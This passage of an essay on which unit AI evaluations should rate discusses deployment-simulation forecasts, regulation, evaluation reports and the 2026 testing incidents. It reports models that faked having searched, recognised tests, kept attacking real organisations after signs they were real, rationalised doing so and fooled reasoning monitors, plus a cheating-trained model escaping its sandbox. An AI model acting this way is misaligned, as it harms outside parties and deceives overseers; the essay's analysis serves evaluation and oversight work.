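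| Hate | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 2.1% → 5.7% |
| Extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% |
| Sexual content | 88.7 → 110.2 | 100.3 → 92.1 | 3.9% → 6.7% |
| Harassment | 56.0 → 63.4 | 37.6 → 36.5 | 19.0% → 21.0% |

The Challenging Prompts missed the rise in extremism and wrongly showed violent wrongdoing getting worse. The simulation got both directions right but missed the rises in sexual content and harassment. For this release, each method was right for seven of the nine categories. Over three releases, the simulation was more accurate for large changes. When a real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 12 times out of 13, compared with 7 for the Challenging Prompts. For smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times out of 14 and the Challenging Prompts 9 times.

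Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the simulated and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds are many times more common than others in every release, so any method that puts them in roughly the right order will have a high correlation. The simulation did no better on average than a forecast that nothing would change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and it was better for only 11 of the 20 kinds. The correlation also measures only how well the simulation predicts real rates, not how well ordinary tests do.

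The no-change forecast succeeded, which gives some support to attaching a record to a product and keeping it when the model changes, at least when both models come from the same company and series. But such a record can't reveal new behaviour. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. No earlier record contained this, but an audit of the simulated replies would have found it before release.

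The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for the same behaviour. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the software in the simulation and in ChatGPT. They estimate that without those differences, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. Keeping the model and the conversations the same was evidently not enough for accurate forecasts, which favours ratings that also specify the software around the model.

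The study also shows that traditional tests are easy to recognise. When asked to classify records of its own runs, GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

These results cover only single replies in ChatGPT, exclude business customers and uploaded files, and come from OpenAI's assessment of its own models. Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on files and services that change. For OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the researchers had a language model imitate the tools, using a copy of the code from the right date and examples of past tool responses. Another model, shown a real and a simulated run, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5%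 of the time, up from 11.6% without the code and examples. The method is therefore promising for agents, but a realistic simulation doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. The Codex experiment roughly reproduced the known rates for GPT-5.4 and produced forecasts for GPT-5.5, but the researchers didn't check those forecasts against later use, which they did in the ChatGPT study.

### Narrow and broad ratings

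Raters can measure a narrow unit precisely, such as one agent in one office, but the result applies to few cases. A rating of a broad unit, such as a model, covers many cases but assumes that results carry over to settings nobody has tested. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe a small version of this trade-off in questionnaires. Stating that nobody is trying to manipulate the model may make its answers more accurate, but the answers then cover fewer situations.

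Suppose a tester can run 1,000 rollouts. The agent misbehaves in 20% of rollouts on average, and its misbehaviour rate varies between settings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The tester can run every rollout in one setting, or 50 in each of 20 randomly chosen settings. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when the rating is used to predict the agent's misbehaviour rate.

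| Rating | Average over all settings | The setting tested in the narrow rating | One new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (1 setting, 1,000 rollouts) | 10 | 1 | 14 |
| Broad (20 settings, 50 rollouts each) | 3 | 10 | 10 |

The narrow rating is excellent for the office it came from, but the broad rating is the better choice everywhere else. The broad rating suits a regulator who cares about the average, but a single company's rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Testing more settings would reduce the 3-point uncertainty in the average but hardly change the 10-point standard deviation, which reflects real differences between settings. If the standard deviation were 1 point, the broad rating would be good enough for almost everyone, and narrow ratings would be a waste of money.

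So the right breadth depends on how much behaviour varies, which raters can measure in the settings they can test. But they can't tell from tests alone whether real settings resemble the tested ones. If the agent behaves 5 points better whenever it recognises a test, every prediction in the table is off by another 5 points, and raters couldn't see this in the test results.

Rare disasters are even harder to predict. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young add that a few severe deviations can change the assessment of a broad property such as safety, so an accurate average may miss the most important behaviour.

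### A study that would settle the choice

A larger version of OpenAI's study, covering agents instead of chat, would show which unit to rate. Several companies would share deployment logs, with private details removed, from agents that combine different models, scaffolds, instructions and identities. Each component would have to appear in more than one combination so that the researchers could separate its effect from those of the others.

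Before the agents started work, the researchers would register one forecast of each agent's rate of misconduct for each unit. The model rating would predict the same rate for every agent built on that model. The whole-agent rating would predict the same rate wherever that agent worked. The rating of the agent in its environment would use tests in a copy of its workplace, and the identity rating would use the past record under the agent's name. A fifth forecast, that each workplace's previous rate will continue, would show whether any of the tests added information.

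After a fixed period, judges who didn't know the forecasts would apply the same definition of misconduct to the logs as to the tests. The researchers could then score each forecast with the rule that Williams and colleagues registered. If an agent misbehaves in K of N jobs, and the forecast was p, the penalty per job is

penalty = −[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 50 of 1,000 jobs. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecast of 5% would get a penalty of 0.199, one of 9% would get 0.210, and one of 1% would get 0.240. The last two are both wrong by 4 percentage points, but the one that understates the risk gets the larger penalty, which is appropriate for safety.

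If the forecast based on the model alone did about as well as the narrower ones on agents and workplaces not used in the tests, there would be little reason to produce more specific ratings. If only the forecast based on the copied workplace did well, broad ratings would be unsafe to rely on. The answer could differ between capability and propensity, or between leaking data and deleting files, so each needs its own comparison.

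At GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking, about 35 cases per 100,000 replies, researchers would need about 285,000 replies to find 100 cases. ChatGPT easily produces that many, but one company's invoice agent would not, so the study would have to begin with more common misconduct. The logs would also leave out agents that did so badly in testing that nobody deployed them. A test that correctly kept the worst agents out of use would look less predictive than it is, because only agents with similar, acceptable scores would remain to compare. Researchers could reduce this problem by also studying low-scoring agents in jobs where a person approves every action, and counting the misconduct those agents attempt.

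## Who can act on a rating and who answers for it

Rating the unit that best predicts misconduct is of little use if nobody who sees a bad score can act on it. A rater could therefore rate separately what each party can change. The developer can retrain the model, the company that makes the scaffold can remove a tool, and the deployer (whoever puts the agent to work) can rewrite the agent's instructions or have a person approve its actions.

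| Party | What it can change | A rating it could act on |
|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Training, and whether to release the model | The model, averaged over many scaffolds and uses |
| Scaffold's maker | Tools, memory, approval steps, default prompts | The scaffold, alone or with a stated model |
| Deployer | Instructions, identity, permissions, oversight | The agent in its own workplace |

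In the simulated Hong Kong firm, for example, adding controls available to a deployer stopped the ineligible emails without any change to the model. A model rating based on those runs would have placed responsibility on the model's developer, which could do little about the problem.

Control is a rougher guide to who needs which rating than the table suggests. A deployer can't retrain a model but can choose a different one, so model ratings are useful to it too. Anthropic makes both the Claude models and the Claude Code scaffold, so it belongs in two rows. If a fault appears only when a certain model uses a certain tool, either the model's developer or the tool's developer could remove it. Each party needs at least one rating that will change when it improves its own part, but that doesn't mean it can ignore the other ratings.

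### Which unit the rules use

The EU's AI Act sets one group of duties for general-purpose models and another for AI systems. A model becomes part of a system once somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. The company that puts a general-purpose model on the market, its "provider", must document it and give information to those who build on it. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider of such a model must also test it adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply regardless of which products use the model.

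The Act classifies systems by their use. A system that screens job applicants is normally high-risk, while one that books travel normally isn't, even if both contain the same model and scaffold. The provider of a high-risk system must declare its accuracy in the instructions for use, so that figure describes the whole system, not just the model. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system, and has duties concerning input data and logs only as far as it controls them. This limit follows the argument from control. An agent usually counts as a system, so the Act is classifying something close to an agent in a class of environments.

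Responsibility can also move from the original provider to another company. A company that turns a general assistant into a tool for screening applicants takes on the provider's duties for that high-risk system, as does a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system. The original provider normally still has to cooperate with the new one.

The test for changes to a model is cruder. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, and its duties then cover only the modification. Compute is a doubtful measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible.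 In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems to a greater degree than the original model did. Anthropic doesn't say how much compute the training used, but a modification could plausibly change a model's behaviour a great deal while using well under a third of the original compute.

AI developers' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for models. A framework names a dangerous capability, and a model that reaches it requires stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models were low as of 15 July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

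A model threshold suits a developer, which has to decide on safeguards before anyone has built products on the model. But how much a model speeds up research also depends on people and tools. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the acceleration came from them using models as assistants. The same model might speed up research much less at a company that is not as well organised.

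### The Illinois audit law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses the model as its basic unit. It covers frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028 these developers must publish a framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities and hire an independent auditor every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires such audits.

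The audit itself covers a different unit, the company. The auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. The auditor doesn't have to run new tests on any model, so a developer with a badly behaved model could pass if it had followed its procedures. The audit could still reveal problems that a model score would miss, such as a framework that nobody at the company follows.

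The Act also leaves out some of what happens before release. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but supplying the model to someone mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. The developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. Such an incident generally involves death, injury or catastrophic damage, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. The break-ins that several companies disclosed in 2026 probably wouldn't have counted as critical safety incidents.

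The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It exempts testing before a model or system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It is unclear how this applies to a test that was meant to be isolated but that somebody connected to the internet by mistake.

### Four laboratories and one testing company

That mistake happened at Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for AI developers. Its tests gave models fictional targets, but some test environments had live internet access, and models broke into real organisations. Anthropic disclosed such cases in July 2026, and Meta and OpenAI did so later. Google then confirmed that Gemini had reached three companies during an Irregular test in May (Willison, 2026). In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the models escaped from an isolated environment.

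Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to a total of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another case, software that Claude Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic's prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that they did.

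Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". But it admitted that its own monitoring and checks had been inadequate, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and notified the affected organisations four days later.

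*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes, from CNN, a statement in which Meta attributed the model's internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". The statement acknowledged that the model had exploited a security vulnerability at another company, but gave no other cause. NPR's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls the statement "very brief and vague". A person who spoke to Mann for *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model had also changed the other company's internal systems. Meta was still investigating at the time, so the statement wasn't necessarily its final judgment on the model's conduct.

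Both companies initially put most of the blame on the test setup. Anthropic also published how many runs it had checked and what each model did, which gave outsiders some basis for questioning its conclusion, while Meta's statement gave them almost none. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) rejected the excuse, calling misconfigurations with testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

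In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular accepts that, through human error, it gave a fictional company a name that matched a real domain. It attributes its customers' later disclosures to the same underlying issue as one of Anthropic's incidents. Irregular argues that the incident doesn't reveal "anything particularly notable about the capabilities or behavior of any specific AI model", because most leading models could have exploited the poorly protected site.

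That is a reasonable point about capability, but it doesn't follow for propensity, because an agent that can break into a site may still stop once it recognises that the site belongs to a real company.

### What Anthropic changed its mind about

In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment and revised its conclusion. It had found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had also rerun the models from points within the original incidents, sometimes changing the evidence available to them. The table compares Anthropic's two accounts of the three models in the original disclosure.

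| Model | July account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the target was real and continued | Almost never questioned whether the target was in scope, but attacked much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised it |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Noticed signs of the real internet, then talked itself back into believing in a simulation | Kept attacking when the signs became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
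| Internal research model | Stopped when it realised the target was real | Stopped, but continued in most reruns |

Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to two faults in the models. They interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic also regrets making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them.

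A single incident is a poor basis for a rating, as the internal model's case shows. In July, its decision to stop was Anthropic's main evidence that newer models might behave better. The reruns suggest that the decision was at least partly due to luck.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the cases as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. The cases shared a testing partner, which supports that reading. But in a separate test by AISI, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a misconfiguration can't explain that case.

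### What each rating would have recorded

With the right test, a rating of the model would have distinguished Mythos 5 from its successors. In Anthropic's later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning before the incidents because they had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within its intended scope.

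The 80% is also far higher than the rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Most of those runs never presented the same temptation, and they involved several models. A rating averaged over all of them would have looked excellent, while one based on the simulation looks alarming, and much of that contrast comes from the choice of weights.

Someone rating the whole agent would have had to decide which agent to rate, because the models ran without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's public products. Anthropic found that one product's cyber classifiers, filters that block prohibited hacking, would have stopped all three original incidents. The classifiers in Claude Code's automatic mode would have stopped two. A good rating of a public product could therefore have badly misled Irregular, which was working with a different agent, even if it was accurate for customers. The agent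 rating would also have covered the prompt, which included a false statement that there was no internet access and didn't define what was in scope.

An assessor rating the test environment would have recorded a connection that should have been closed, and could have warned several laboratories at once. Inspecting the environment directly would have been far more efficient than waiting for misconduct, since Irregular found such incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. But the environment would have received the same rating whether a model attacked a real company or left it alone.

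Records made after an incident can also make it unclear which unit caused it. The OECD's incident monitor has two AI-generated entries that appear to describe Meta's case. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) attributes the incident to the testing partner's misconfiguration and mentions changes to the other company's systems. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) refers to "a misconfigured AI model" and reports no damage. Anyone counting incidents by cause could file the same event under either the environment or the model.

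### Can each party blame another?

Critics of separate ratings can cite this episode. If the developer answers only for the model and the tester only for the environment, each has a reason to blame the other. Meta pointed to Irregular's mistake, while Irregular said almost any leading model could easily have broken into the site. The organisations whose systems were broken into had no say in the model or the environment.

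Shares of responsibility for an accident don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose that one test in 1,000 has an open connection and presents the same temptation as Anthropic's simulation. A model that takes the harmful action 80% of the time in that situation would cause harm in an average of 0.8 of every 1,000 tests, and a model that takes it 30% of the time would cause harm in 0.3. Either figure would fall to zero if every environment were sealed or if the model always stopped. Each party could have prevented all of the harm, so neither is excused because the other could have prevented it too.

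Duties can overlap in the same way. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system both have duties. Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to seal and check the environment, state what is in scope and monitor each run, and it follows the same practices itself. Prompts should include an instruction not to use the internet, rather than a claim that there is no internet access. The instruction remains useful even if someone has left the connection open.

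Contracts could also cover what happens after a test. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator that discovers a fault three months later could tell a customer which runs used the faulty setup. Without records of the setup used for each run, the customer can't tell which scores to discard.

Overlapping duties provide less protection if the checks fail together. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims to be in a simulation misled them too. If a developer and a tester had both relied on such monitors, each could have done their duty and still missed the attack. A check of the network connection wouldn't have depended on anything the model wrote.

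## What an evaluation report should state

The report published with a score has to describe the agent the testers ran and the conditions they ran it in, because someone who sees only the score has no records of the test runs. Anthropic had kept such records, so it could search its old runs for break-ins.

Company announcements often leave this out. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models and published comparison tables. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the new models' scores ranged from 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that nobody had run the four models in one experiment. Google and Meta tested their own models and took their competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard.

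Two companies can also publish very different scores for the same model. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3%. Marie suspects the companies used different benchmark versions, scaffolds, tools, budgets or scoring, but readers can't tell which without a fuller report from each company.

### The fields of a report

These fields would let a reader work out what the testers rated.

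| Field | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the score should predict, for which agents and settings | Readers take a score for one agent as a score for its model |
| Model | Exact version, provider, reasoning setting, temperature | The provider may have ignored the requested reasoning level |
| Scaffold | Name, version, memory, retry and stopping rules | An update changes the agent but not its name |
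| Tools | Every tool and skill, with its permissions | An agent without the right tool looks incompetent |
| Instructions | Full text, including anything the scaffold adds | A few extra lines may have multiplied the misconduct |
| Assigned identity | Full text, or "none" | A new personality file may have removed a safety rule |
| Environment | Tasks, data, network access, other people and agents, starting state | Readers assume that a clean test resembles a busy office |
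| Safeguards | Which filters, monitors and approval steps were on | Customers get a different agent from the one in the test |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, time, steps and attempts, and how many runs reached them | An agent that ran out of time looks incapable |
| Runs | Number of tasks, runs per task, excluded runs, margin of error | Luck looks like a real difference |
| Scoring | What counted as success or misconduct, and who or what judged it | A shortcut earns full marks |

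*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a minimum standard that covers much of the same ground. It also recommends that evaluators separate what the agent attempted, what it technically completed, whether it complied with policy, and what an outside party verified. For example, a payment system might accept an agent's refund even though the refund breaks the shop's rules and the money never reaches the customer. Recording only a "success" would hide both the violation and the missing money. However, the standard puts prompts under the scaffold and has no entry for an assigned identity or for the claim.

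A reader can't fill in a missing field by guessing. For example, Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons, although a reader might expect it to raise accuracy.

A report should state the version of the agent's scaffold because products change. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, runs every model through the same published code rather than testing inside commercial products, partly because nobody can reproduce a score once the product updates. Anthropic distinguishes the scaffold from the evaluation harness, the software that sets the tasks and grades the runs. The report should state the harness's version too, since it can also change between tests.

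### Model, Scaffold and World

*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, offers a more compact scheme, the Model, Scaffold and World framework, which separates three possible sources of an agent's performance. Its reporting template has four headings: Identity, Policy, Budget and Trace. "Identity" presumably means which model or software ran, rather than a character written for the agent.

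The paper applies the scheme to claims that AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics. Somebody often divides a hard proof into smaller steps, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks each one. If mathematicians chose the steps, saying "the model solved it" leaves out a large part of the work. A report on such a system could combine the two lists into a grid, as in the illustrative entries below.

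| | Identity | Policy | Budget | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Version and provider | Reasoning setting | Tokens | Everything it wrote |
| Scaffold | Name and version | When it retries or changes approach | Attempts allowed | Every tool request |
| World | Proof assistant and library of known theorems | What the agent may look up, and who may help | Hours of human help | Every source and hint |

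The paper audited public reports of solved problems and found that they lacked the information needed to separate the model's contribution from that of its surroundings. A completed grid would supply that information, but to measure the contributions, researchers would have to run the same model without the human hints, or a different model with them.

The World row is the most useful addition. Reports on agents usually name the model and often the scaffold. But an agent that can search the web may find a published solution, and only a record of its sources would show that.

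### Hugging Face's guide

A report with every field filled in can still mislead if the scoring is faulty. In November 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, published the guide *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and colleagues, 2026). According to the guide, the work includes defining tasks that reflect expert knowledge, scoring them reliably and checking that the results support the claims. A companion post, *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026), lists the guide's main decisions as choosing the claim, checking the verifier, reporting uncertainty and deciding what to make public.

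*Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a summary from the Korean PyTorch community, describes the main example in Hugging Face's guide to building agent evaluations, which rebuilds a public task in eight steps. In the task, the agent receives a Raman spectrum of graphene, a curve of the laser light that the material scatters, and has to fit mathematical curves to its peaks. The ratio between two peaks indicates how many defects the material has.

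The guide tested its scoring with a script that read the peaks' heights without fitting anything. The script got the expected ratio on all eight tasks, so a verifier that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. The guide then added a check on the fitted values for each peak. Benchmark writers could try a deliberately lazy solution like this before testing any agent, and report its score.

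The guide also shows why a report should break down the failures. The open model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 of its 24 runs (eight tasks, three runs each), a pass rate of 46%. In 11 of the failed runs it never produced a results file, and in only two did it fit the curves wrongly. Its main problem therefore seems to have been delivering its work, though a reader who saw only the pass rate might conclude that it is poor at fitting curves. A different scaffold, or a reminder to save the file, might prevent many of these failures. Eight synthetic spectra are also far too few to rate a model's scientific skill, and the guide treats them as a development set.

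The guide ends with a six-item checklist and a table of what to publish and what to protect for each of the tasks, environment, verifier, records and results. This is more practical than a general call for openness, because developers may train on public benchmark answers or agents may look them up, while publishing the scaffold's version creates neither problem.

### How much computing the agent could use

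The summary of the Hugging Face guide also cites an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which moving OpenAI models from Codex to the Terminus-2 scaffold lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap shrank when the agents had more time for each task, so the audit attributed the difference more to time limits than to ability. Readers could not have learned this from a report that omitted the time limit.

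McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI measured how scores change with inference compute, the computing a model uses while it works (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in one simple scaffold. Each model attempted each task five times without feedback on its answers and five times being told whether each answer was correct.

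Each run had a budget of between 5 million and 30 million tokens, often far more than testers usually allow. When a conversation grew too long, the scaffold replaced earlier parts with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the software ended the run if the model kept repeating itself. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the average gain for each tenfold increase in tokens.

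| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Budget tested, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
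| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench scores rose little because the benchmark's usual budget was already close to the largest one tested. Relative to the size of the budget increase, the gain was almost as large as FrontierMath's. HealthBench scores barely improved with 625 times the usual budget. The two largest gains are uncertain because their margins of error are nearly as wide as the gains, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

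McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve in place of a single score. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, the curve is

S(t) = (runs that have solved their task within t tokens) / (all runs)

Suppose model A solves 40% of tasks within 1 million tokens and 45% within 10 million, while model B solves 30% and 60%. Model A would rank first with the smaller budget and model B with the larger one. The budget can similarly affect comparisons between generations of models. In the AISI study, newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more consistently. A test with a fixed small budget could therefore miss much of the progress.

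The end of the curve also shows whether the test stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and convert it to a gain per tenfold increase:

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

If an agent scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 63% at 10 million, the slope is 3/0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. A slope under 1 point is treated as nearly flat. In a separate set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. A regulator who wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do should read those scores as minimums.

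A report doesn't always need a curve. In a July note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) says that a raw score is fine if a larger budget hardly changes it, provided that the testers allowed a reasonable budget. HealthBench fits that description, at least in AISI's scaffold. But testers have to try a larger budget at least once to find out whether the score changes. Below the limit, the curve needs no extra runs, because the software only has to record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded.

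A report should state its scoring rule as carefully as its budget. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, even when the model received no feedback showing which one that was. Counting only the first or the last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often produced a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A buyer who will receive only one answer needs one of these stricter scores.

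Feedback has a similar effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more answers added 25.2 points when the software marked each one right or wrong, and 9.3 when it didn't. A programmer with automatic tests can realistically provide such feedback, but few people asking an expert question already have the answer. Splitting the same total budget among ten separate runs also raised the score on that benchmark, from 42% to 61%, when a question counted as solved if at least one run was correct. So a report should include the number of attempts and the feedback along with the tokens.

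AISI's study measured capability, but the budget can also affect propensity, because a longer run gives an agent more chances to misbehave. If an agent had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking data per step, it would leak in about 10% of 100-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs. Real risks won't be this regular, but a leak rate from short tests is weak evidence about an agent that works all day.

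### Safeguards and system cards

A developer describes a new model and its tests in a system card. Many of the results concern the model with some of the usual safeguards removed, although the card's name suggests a complete system. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model released with different safeguards, and they share one card. Readers therefore need to know whether each result was obtained with Fable's safeguards, Mythos's safeguards or none.

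Testing without safeguards gives the best estimate of what somebody could do after getting around them. Testing with Fable's safeguards is more relevant to a company that buys Fable. The results can differ greatly, because a product's filters can stop attacks that the model would otherwise carry out. If the safeguards vary between tests, the card should specify them for each test rather than rely on a general statement at the front.

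Launch tables should also give a source for every score. Marie noticed that OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra repeats a row of four Terminal-Bench scores from Anthropic's table, in the same order, and takes this as strong evidence that OpenAI imported them. But both companies could have copied the benchmark's leaderboard. Marie accepts reusing published scores if the company names the source and the conditions match, but objects to comparing a new model in its best configuration with competitors' older results from weaker ones. A column listing the source, scaffold and reasoning setting would make such comparisons easy to spot.

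### A specimen record

A useful record can fit on a page. This one describes Fern, an invented email assistant for a furniture shop.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often Fern 3.2 sends a customer's details to someone who shouldn't have them while handling shop email |
| Model | Model M, version of 14 September 2026, medium reasoning, from its developer's own service |
| Scaffold | Scaffold S 4.1; memory empty at the start of each run |
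| Tools | Read and send email, search orders; no web or shell |
| Instructions | 640 words, full text attached |
| Assigned identity | Three versions (plain, friendly, brisk), full text attached |
| Environment | Copy of the shop's inbox in three settings; testers confirmed that the network was closed |
| Safeguards | Filter on outgoing email off; no human approval |
| Budget | 2 million tokens and 30 minutes per run; 3% of runs reached a limit |
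| Runs | 40 jobs, each run 5 times in 9 combinations of setting and identity: 1,800 in total |
| Scoring | Script compares every sent email with the customer records; a person checked 100 runs |
| Result | 3.2% of runs (2.4% to 4.0%, counting only chance between runs); 1% to 11% across settings; 2.5% to 3.9% across identities |

The result comes from these nine rates.

| Setting | Plain | Friendly | Brisk | Average |
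|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only staff can write to the inbox | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Customers can write to it | 3% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Customers can write to it, and a manager presses for speed | 8% | 14% | 11% | 11% |
| Weighted 50:40:10 | 2.5% | 3.9% | 3.2% | 3.2% |

The weights are the shop's estimate of how often each setting occurs, so the headline rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.4 × 4% + 0.1 × 11% = 3.2%. Another shop with impatient managers could use the 11% instead. It might also choose the plain identity, but each of the nine rates comes from only 200 runs, so the gap between 8% and 14% could be chance.

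The record describes Fern with its email filter off. If the shop normally keeps the filter on, the testers could run it over the emails Fern sent during the test and count how many leaks it would have caught. This would take much less work than repeating 1,800 runs, but it would give only an estimate, because Fern might reword an email after the filter blocked it.

### Cost and secrecy

Most of the record costs almost nothing to produce, because the testers already know which model, tools and prompts they used, and their software can save these details with each run. The range is expensive because it requires testing more combinations of setting and identity. At the average of $1.84 per rollout that Kapoor and colleagues paid, Fern's 1,800 runs would cost about $3,300, compared with $370 for one setting and one identity.

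Harder tasks can cost far more. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues) reports that testing several of the agents on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits, not including engineers' pay. So testing nine combinations could cost hundreds of thousands. Large token budgets also raise the cost. AISI's limit on SWE-Bench Pro allowed up to 15 billion tokens for one model under one feedback condition, though most runs ended well before the limit.

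A tester who can do only 200 runs could still divide them among Fern's nine combinations, with about 22 runs for each. That might be enough to show that misconduct is much more common under a demanding manager.

Secrecy is a harder problem. A company may have spent months on a prompt or scaffold that a competitor could quickly copy, and publishing the exact wording of a safety rule may help someone get around it. Full records of runs can expose customers' emails. Chen and colleagues report that leading laboratories now release summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the original text, which leaves outside evaluators with less to check.

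A company can keep a prompt private and still let others confirm that it hasn't changed. It can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text that would almost certainly differ if anyone edited a single character. An independent evaluator could then read the prompt in confidence and check that it matches the hash.

How much that matters depends on the unit of rating. A shop that buys Fern as a finished product gets the secret prompt with it, so a version number and a hash may be enough to show that the rating applies. Secrecy weakens a claim about the model much more, because nobody outside the company can tell whether the model avoided the leaks by itself or followed a rule in the prompt. An operator who plans to rewrite the prompt also needs to see its text, since deleting that rule could undo the result.

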